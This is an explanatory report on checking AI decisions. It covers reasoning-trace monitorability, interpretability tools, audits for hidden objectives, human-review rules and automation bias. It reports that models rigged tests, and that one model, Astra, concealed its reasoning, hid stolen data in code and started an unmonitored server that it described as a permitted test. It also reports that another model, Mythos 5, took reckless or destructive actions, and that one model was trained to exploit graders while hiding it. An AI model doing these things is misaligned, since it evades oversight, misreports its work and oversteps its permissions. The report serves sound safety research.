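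Investigators can't establish what an agent did by asking it. They can use the command log to check whether a test ran, provided the agent can't edit the log. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, though that request is also a self-report.

### Useful without being faithful

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. Suppose an agent that is supposed to repair a program decides to rig the program's tests instead, and its trace contains the words "Let's hack". A monitor can catch the decision from those words even if the trace omits most of what produced it. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Conversely, a trace might record every step in jargon too dense for any monitor to follow.

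OpenAI's 2025 work measures monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some are hint experiments in which the monitor has to detect the hint's influence. Others test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took to solve a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem. The rest test whether the monitor can detect behaviour that a program can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

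The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that catches 80% of the misbehaviour and clears 90% of the runs without any scores 0.72. But the score ignores how common misbehaviour is, so it can't show what share of flags are right. OpenAI's own monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or about one in 1,600. If that were the true rate, a monitor with those 80% and 90% rates would be right in only about one flag in 200, much worse than the cargo model.

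*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, recommends monitoring a model's stated reasoning as an additional layer of safety, but warns against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence that the model did nothing wrong. Incriminating reasoning gives investigators something specific to check. If the reasoning looks harmless, the model may have done nothing wrong, or it may have done something wrong that its stated reasoning omitted.

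### Tasks that need written reasoning

Evidence on whether reasoning traces reveal misbehaviour appears to conflict. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploit flaws in their training or follow malicious instructions, this is often explicit in their traces. But according to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when models learned in training to exploit planted hints for reward, this appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time.

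Much of the difference probably depends on how hard the misbehaviour is. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to write out its reasoning, which may be only a habit, from its need to do so. The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and never back down. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, and there are more steps than the stack can perform, the model has to write an intermediate result in its trace, which then enters the bottom of the stack as part of the text.

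A model needs a chain of written reasoning to plan a break-in across several computer systems, but not to copy a hinted answer. In a hint experiment, it can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still give the hinted answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments in which difficult enough tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. Hint experiments may therefore understate how much a model's written reasoning would reveal about a complicated plot.

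The argument has limits that matter in security work. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, and the incriminating part might be missing. It also assumes that words keep their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default because models learn from human text, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. Many harmful acts are also easy enough that a model may not need to write out its reasoning. The port's model, for example, can let a smuggler's container through by writing only "clear".

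### How training makes traces less informative

Developers mostly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and leaves the trace ungraded, so traces can contain things the final answer would not. Korbak and colleagues list several ways traces could become less revealing. A developer may grade the trace directly, for example to make it shorter or politer. Rewarding agreeable answers may also change the traces, because the same weights generate both. Long training on outcomes alone can make the writing drift away from legible English. Newer designs that reason in internal numbers may not need to write anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also mentions cases in which the trace was included in the grading by mistake.

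In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured two ways that training can make a model harder to monitor, and tried to reverse both. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning traces. On hard science questions, a judge model's rating of how complete and readable the traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They also trained a small model to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor, until the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating.

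Their remedy is a further stage of training that rewards each trace for how well it predicts the output that follows it:

r = (1/|o|) × [ log p(o | x, z) − log ( (1/n) Σ p(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, z the trace, o the output and |o| its length in tokens, and z₁ to zₙ are all the traces sampled for the same prompt. If the output is the single token "open", with a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average of 0.2 across all the sampled traces, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If every trace makes "open" equally likely, the reward is zero, because the trace adds no information about the output beyond what is in the prompt. A model could exploit this reward by developing a private code between trace and output, so Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in which outputs follow a given trace.

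On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the lost score. For the cheating model, the monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of the honest runs. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. The method makes real progress without ever showing the model which monitor it will face. However, the monitor still misses about 63% of the cheats, and this was in a small model that researchers had deliberately made to cheat.

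Until recently the leading developers' measurements were reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI reported, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning traces, such as writing them entirely in lowercase or avoiding certain words. None of the 13 models complied more than 15.4% of the time, and a model that can't follow such instructions would presumably struggle to hide a plot from someone reading its trace.

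That result did not hold for GPT-6 Astra six months later. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra complied with such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its trace with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces. It observed that the ability grew during reinforcement learning, whereas further training had reduced it in an open model OpenAI studied in March.

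Astra's traces are also less informative than Sol's when neither model is asked to hide anything. Astra's are often shorter and sometimes empty, and the difference mostly disappears when the traces are equally long, though it remains in a few tests. For instance, when a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to that opinion.

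The necessity argument is also weaker for Astra, which could do many more tasks than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so hidden misconduct may still be confined to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. Most of the evasion happened because testers told Astra to evade monitoring. In one test, they asked it to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems while doing a real coding task. A sensitive monitor designed for that test, which had access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning trace, missed almost nothing. Monitors with access only to the trace did much worse. However, in one run that a monitor with access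 to both failed to catch, Astra had started a model on an unmonitored server and described this as a permitted test.

Agencies that rely on traces should therefore ask for measurements on the exact model they use, and repeat them after every update. They should also monitor the model's actions, though these can mislead too. Astra was easier than Sol to catch from its actions alone, but in one test this was only because Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous code, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata.

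### Probes and sparse features

If the text can't be trusted, one can look at the computation. While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest way to read them is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. In its usual form, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. To build a probe for forged paperwork, engineers would run the port's model on a few thousand consignments whose paperwork they know to be genuine or forged, then fit w and b to tell the two apart.

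Probes take little enough compute to run on every output, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. A probe might detect the shipper's nationality even if the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Probes also detect only the properties that someone chose to label.

Sparse features don't require anyone to choose the concept in advance. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns drawn from a very large dictionary, with only a few patterns active at once. In a common version, the sparse autoencoder, training minimises

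‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h from the patterns dᵢ, and the second penalises using many of them. The strength fᵢ is how active pattern dᵢ is. Researchers then read texts in which a pattern is strongly active and label the pattern, for example "Texas" or "avoiding suspicion". The label is a person's guess at what those texts have in common, and a pattern with a plausible label may also be active in other kinds of text.

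### Tracing a computation

A list of active features doesn't show which of them produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) connected the features into attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. An attribution graph maps intermediate steps between input and output, whereas a feature attribution scores the inputs. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute, which had 30 million features for Haiku. Extra nodes represent the substitute's errors, and nobody can interpret these nodes. Software then calculates how strongly each feature influences the others and discards the weak links, and researchers group the remaining features by meaning.

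The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. When Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Interventions like this provide evidence about causes, which a probe does not.

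A medical example is closer to a decision an agency might face. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, a question that fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

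The same method can test a model's account of its own reasoning. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95. Asked how, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows a different method, in which one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 and another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The model also uses this fact in other contexts, such as predicting the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for this fact with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

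Haiku's explanation correctly justifies the answer but falsely describes how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a separate process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models, all mid-sized, represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, somewhat like moving the hand of a clock. An officer who receives a sensible explanation from the port's model may have sound reasons for opening the container and still not know what triggered the recommendation.

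The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs don't explain how the model directs its attention between words, which is sometimes the crucial step. The researchers selected successful cases to publish, so these cases show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are.

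Circuit tracing is also slow. In its 2025 announcement of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Shippers' emails are longer than that. Even at three hours each, the port's 1,040 flagged consignments would take 3,120 hours to analyse, or 390 eight-hour shifts, and most of the analyses would probably fail. Faster tools would reduce the labour, but for now attribution graphs are far better suited to investigating one important failure than to reviewing decisions routinely.

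### Looking for a planted objective

Security agencies may care less about one decision than about whether a model has an unintended aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that grade answers during training, by writing whatever those programs would overrate, and to avoid revealing this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

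Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse features, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it. Because only one team had such limited access, the comparison is suggestive at best. It also doesn't isolate the value of reading the model's internals, since the successful teams could search the training data as well. But an agency that rents a model from a vendor usually has about as much access as the fourth team had.

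### Interpretability in the system cards of 2026

Developers now use some of these methods before they release a model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. This approach checks many outputs for known kinds of problems instead of tracing one output in full.

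In June 2026, Anthropic studied Mythos 5 by combining automated monitoring of its activations with interventions. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and the analysis indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Investigators need to distinguish a mistake from a known violation because the two call for different remedies, but the action looks the same in both cases. The analysis also found signs that the model was treating a task as graded, which some reasoning traces did not show. Suppressing the corresponding activity changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, so the signal had some causal role.

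These results depend on labels that people assigned to patterns, and a pattern labelled "transgression" may respond to something broader, such as any text about rules. They are most useful when a model's reasoning traces become less informative. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's traces as denser and harder to interpret than those of earlier models, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives, after the decline in Astra's traces. An agency can apply such methods itself only if it has the model's weights. Otherwise it depends on what the developer chose to look for and publish, and the developer tested the model on tasks of its own choosing rather than the port's.

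## What the rules on human review require

A port that lets a model choose containers for inspection can involve a person in several ways. An officer can approve each inspection before anyone opens the container. The system can instead send containers to inspection by itself while an officer watches, ready to halt it. Or it can run unattended, and a supervisor can examine a sample of its decisions the following week.

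Approval before each action gives the reviewer the most power over a single case, but the work grows with the number of cases. At five minutes each, the port's 1,040 flags would take almost 87 hours. Supervision with the power to interrupt needs fewer people, but the supervisor has to notice a fault and react before it does harm. Reviewers who check decisions afterwards can take as long as each case needs. They can release a container that officers held by mistake, but they can't undo a missile strike. They can also sample containers that the model cleared, so they may find misses that an officer who approves only flags would never see.

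American and European rules differ in which of these arrangements they require, but they rarely require anyone to measure how well the person performs.

### American weapons and "appropriate" judgment

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The term "appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

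The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The directive distinguishes weapons by what happens after that decision. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. Other autonomous weapons need no further human involvement once activated.

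Even when an operator selects the target, it can be unclear what the weapon may attack. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks. If the swarm does so, it will be relying on a judgment about a situation that no longer exists.

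The directive is more specific about equipment. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must stop the attack or request further input. The technology must also be explainable to relevant staff and open to audit by them.

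Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's research chief oversees work on minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous functions. The directive's statement of policy includes no equivalent for operators, such as the share of wrong targets they must recognise in an exercise. Testers could record the share that operators do recognise during a realistic trial.

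Senior officials also review many types of autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, but this review doesn't cover individual attacks. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons in unclassified form.

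The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it covers a missile that chooses its own target but not an AI agent that chooses which enemy server to disable. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the directive covers agents that draw up plans for commanders, since such an agent may shape an attack without being part of any weapon.

### The rewrite and the 2027 defence bill

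On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the dispute that preceded the memorandum. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

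The memorandum's 90-day deadline passed in early September. No replacement appears to be public yet, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

Several members of Congress wanted firmer rules. In early June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of it, along with parts of a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law on defence policy. Senator Kelly's office (2026) describes the result as codifying Directive 3000.09. That would be a substantial change, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but needs Congress to change a statute.

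The committee kept the word "appropriate" but added detail. According to Liang, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would also have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Most of these requirements describe supervision with a power to interrupt, while the records would support review afterwards. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also prohibit the Pentagon from using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

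The draft would also produce more evidence than the directive does. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Some near misses will presumably be cases where an operator stopped a weapon just in time, so the repository could offer some evidence of how well supervision works, but it would not contain errors that nobody noticed. The Pentagon would also have to assess how the use of AI affects essential combat skills, which operators need to recognise when a machine is wrong.

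The House version, which the full House passed, tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the substance to the department. In the Senate, MeriTalk reports, a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on July 14 over Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of funding. The Senate version was still a committee draft in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two.

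Negotiators have since agreed on a compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported its release on December 9. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The committee's June framework may not have survived the negotiations intact, and it is not yet law.

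### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for policing, migration and border control. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

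Article 14 names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations. A warning may not be enough, since experiments have found that reviewers can know about automation bias and still follow the machine.

For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

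A second checker can prevent many false confirmations if the two people's mistakes are independent. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But both are looking at the same two photographs, and the pairs that fool the first checker will often fool the second. If the second always agrees with the first, the rate stays at one in ten. A second checker may also reject true matches that the first confirmed. If each independently confirms 95% of true matches, both will confirm only about 90%.

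EU or national law can set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to somebody losing their liberty. Other provisions of the Act still forbid the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of remote biometric identification, even when no second person has to check the match.

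Agencies that deploy high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. Providers must state how accurate the system is. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector could work out how often each person rejects a match. But the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure what share of a system's errors the overseers catch. An agency could train its officers and give them an override button without ever planting a known error to see whether they use it. Regulators or technical standards could still require such a test, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

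The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. An autonomous cyber agent in a European military unit is therefore exempt from Article 14, just as its American counterpart is exempt from Directive 3000.09. If the police later adopt a system built for an army, the Act applies to that use. The port's model may also be exempt from Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses at borders mostly concerns people, not cargo.

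Article 14 doesn't yet apply to the systems it covers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and until August 2, 2028 for the rest.

### The passenger-data judgment

A stricter rule already applies to air travel. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, national police units screen passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19).

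The Court required a person to review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on to the authorities that could act on it. Each unit must give its staff clear, objective criteria for judging whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the processing was discriminatory. The unit must document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

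According to European Commission data that the Court cited, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people the software identified were false matches.

That is good evidence that these reviewers did more than approve whatever the software produced. Many of the rejections may have been easy, though, as when a traveller only shares a name with a wanted person. The figure also doesn't show how many matches reviewers wrongly confirmed or rejected, or how many offenders the software never flagged. The Court accepted that the system's suitability depends on the human review working properly, but it set no maximum error rate for the software or the reviewers. Documentation makes it possible to measure the review, but the Court didn't require units to find out how often their reviewers are wrong.

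The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires criteria that people have set in advance. The judges added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. A traveller would then struggle to challenge the match in court, and the reviewer would have nothing definite to check.

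A neural network trained once and then frozen doesn't change its own criteria, so the wording of the ruling's prohibition may not cover it. But it is just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the Court's concern about effective legal remedies applies equally. Attaching a feature attribution to each match would not clearly solve the problem, because the same scores can be compatible with very different model behaviour.

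### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited decisions made solely by algorithms, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively, as all of these policies assumed they could.

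If Green is right, the rules on human review fail to correct algorithms' errors. His more original claim is that they also make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only advises. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the officer who approved the output instead of on the people who bought or built the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an officer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

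For example, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticised. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and relied on the judges' freedom to disagree with a score. It didn't require evidence that judges who had read the warnings could tell a bad score from a good one.

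The strength of Green's second claim depends on what an agency would have done without the rule. Suppose reviewers at the port clear 200 of the 1,000 innocent consignments that the model flags. If the port would have used the model anyway, review has spared 200 shippers a delay. If the port got permission to use the model only because it promised human review, the promise has helped to delay the other 800. An assessment would also have to count the contraband the model finds and the mistakes officers would make without it. Green doesn't show how often agencies get permission only because they promise review, and this probably varies a lot between them. The passenger-data figures also suggest that his first claim is too broad, at least for reviews in which staff have independent records and time to check them.

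Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process. This would make measuring the reviewers' performance a condition of using the system, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 14 clearly does.

### Reasons for review other than catching errors

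Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles a person can play in an automated decision in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), including correcting mistakes, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person affected. They urge lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because someone assigned one role may be badly equipped for another.

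One reply to Green is that review assigns responsibility. If a named officer must approve a decision, a court or commander knows whom to question, and the officer has a reason to take care. The Senate committee's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" expresses this idea. But holding the officer responsible is fair only if the officer had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. An officer who has six seconds per case and a supervisor who discourages delays is close to being what Elish calls a crumple zone. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how the commander could be held responsible for unlawful attacks by the swarm.

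Another reply is that human review allows appeal. A traveller can tell an officer something that isn't in the data, such as that a cancelled flight caused a strange route. Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to contest such decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Appeals can work even if officers are poor at spotting errors unaided, because the person affected points the error out. The traveller must know about the decision and enough of the reasons to dispute it, which is why opacity troubled the Court of Justice. Appeals rarely help people under secret surveillance, who usually don't know there is anything to appeal, and they can't help someone already killed by a missile.

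The remaining reply, held by some philosophers and lawyers, is that a person has a moral claim not to be judged by a machine alone, however accurate it is. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer one basis for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, and a machine can never be in the defendant's position. Neither better software nor proof that human reviewers catch few errors would weaken this argument.

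Aziz Huq disputes such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He suggests that people may have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision, since human judgment is also opaque and biased. Much depends on the stakes. A shipper would probably prefer whichever method wrongly opens fewer containers, but many people would object to a machine deciding to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

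If the moral reply is that people are entitled to have another person consider their case, an officer who approves a list of names without reading the files hasn't met that requirement. These replies give good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't show that human review will catch a system's errors. An agency that cites review as evidence of this needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

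## How well reviewers catch a machine's errors

Suppose two officers at the port separately review the model's 1,040 flags before anyone opens a container. The careful officer upholds 36 of the 40 correct flags and 50 of the 1,000 false ones. The deferential officer upholds 39 of the correct flags and 600 of the false ones. Assume that inspectors open every container whose flag the officer upholds and find any contraband inside.

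| | Real flags upheld | False flags upheld | Share of opened containers with contraband | Contraband missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 10 |
| Deferential officer | 39 | 600 | 6.1% | 11 |
| Careful officer | 36 | 50 | 41.9% | 14 |

Neither officer sees the 10 contraband consignments that the model missed, because the port sends them only flagged consignments. Their review can spare innocent shippers an inspection, but it can't find any extra contraband, and each correct flag they reject adds another missed consignment.

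How often a reviewer overrules the machine is a poor measure of skill, since an officer who tossed a coin would reject about half the flags. The deferential officer rejects 401 flags, or 39%, which would look like vigorous oversight in an annual report.

### Ability and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, to separate a reviewer's skill from their caution. The theory assumes that every case arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Contraband arouses more suspicion than legal cargo on average, but the two overlap because some smugglers have perfect paperwork and some honest shippers have flawed paperwork. The reviewer upholds a flag whenever their suspicion exceeds a threshold.

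Ability, usually written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how much suspicion the reviewer requires. If suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

H is the share of real flags the reviewer upholds, and F is the share of false flags the reviewer upholds. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. If c is positive, the reviewer leans towards rejecting flags, and if it is negative, towards upholding them.

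The careful officer has a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. The deferential officer has a d′ of 1.71 and a c of −1.11, and is therefore both readier to uphold flags and worse at telling real ones from false ones. A supervisor can shift an officer's threshold with an instruction such as "if in doubt, open it". If the careful officer lowered the threshold enough to uphold 39 of the real flags, the formula predicts that about 167 false ones would also be upheld, compared with the deferential officer's 600. The deferential officer could not match that result just by changing how cautious to be, and would need more skill, more time or better information.

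The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Compared with the careful officer, the deferential one finds three more contraband consignments and opens 550 more innocent containers, or about 183 for each extra find. A port might accept that many needless searches to stop a bomb but not to stop untaxed cigarettes.

### Following wrong advice

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission (following a wrong output) and errors of omission (failing to act because the machine raised no alarm). They cite a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist called for shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist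 made the same mistake.

Some people follow the machine because they never look at the contrary evidence, and others look at it but still defer to the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues treat these as different failures. A reminder to check the instruments could help pilots who haven't checked them, but probably not those who checked them and followed the machine anyway.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

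In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a national-security task. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

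People who knew little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

However, changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source. When the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI. Much of what the experiment measured was probably a general willingness to take advice on a hard task.

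A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study, all 25 or younger and with some university education. It measured how often people switched to a wrong AI answer in the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

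Both rates probably understate how often people who started with the right answer abandoned it. The counts suggest that the rates include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI.

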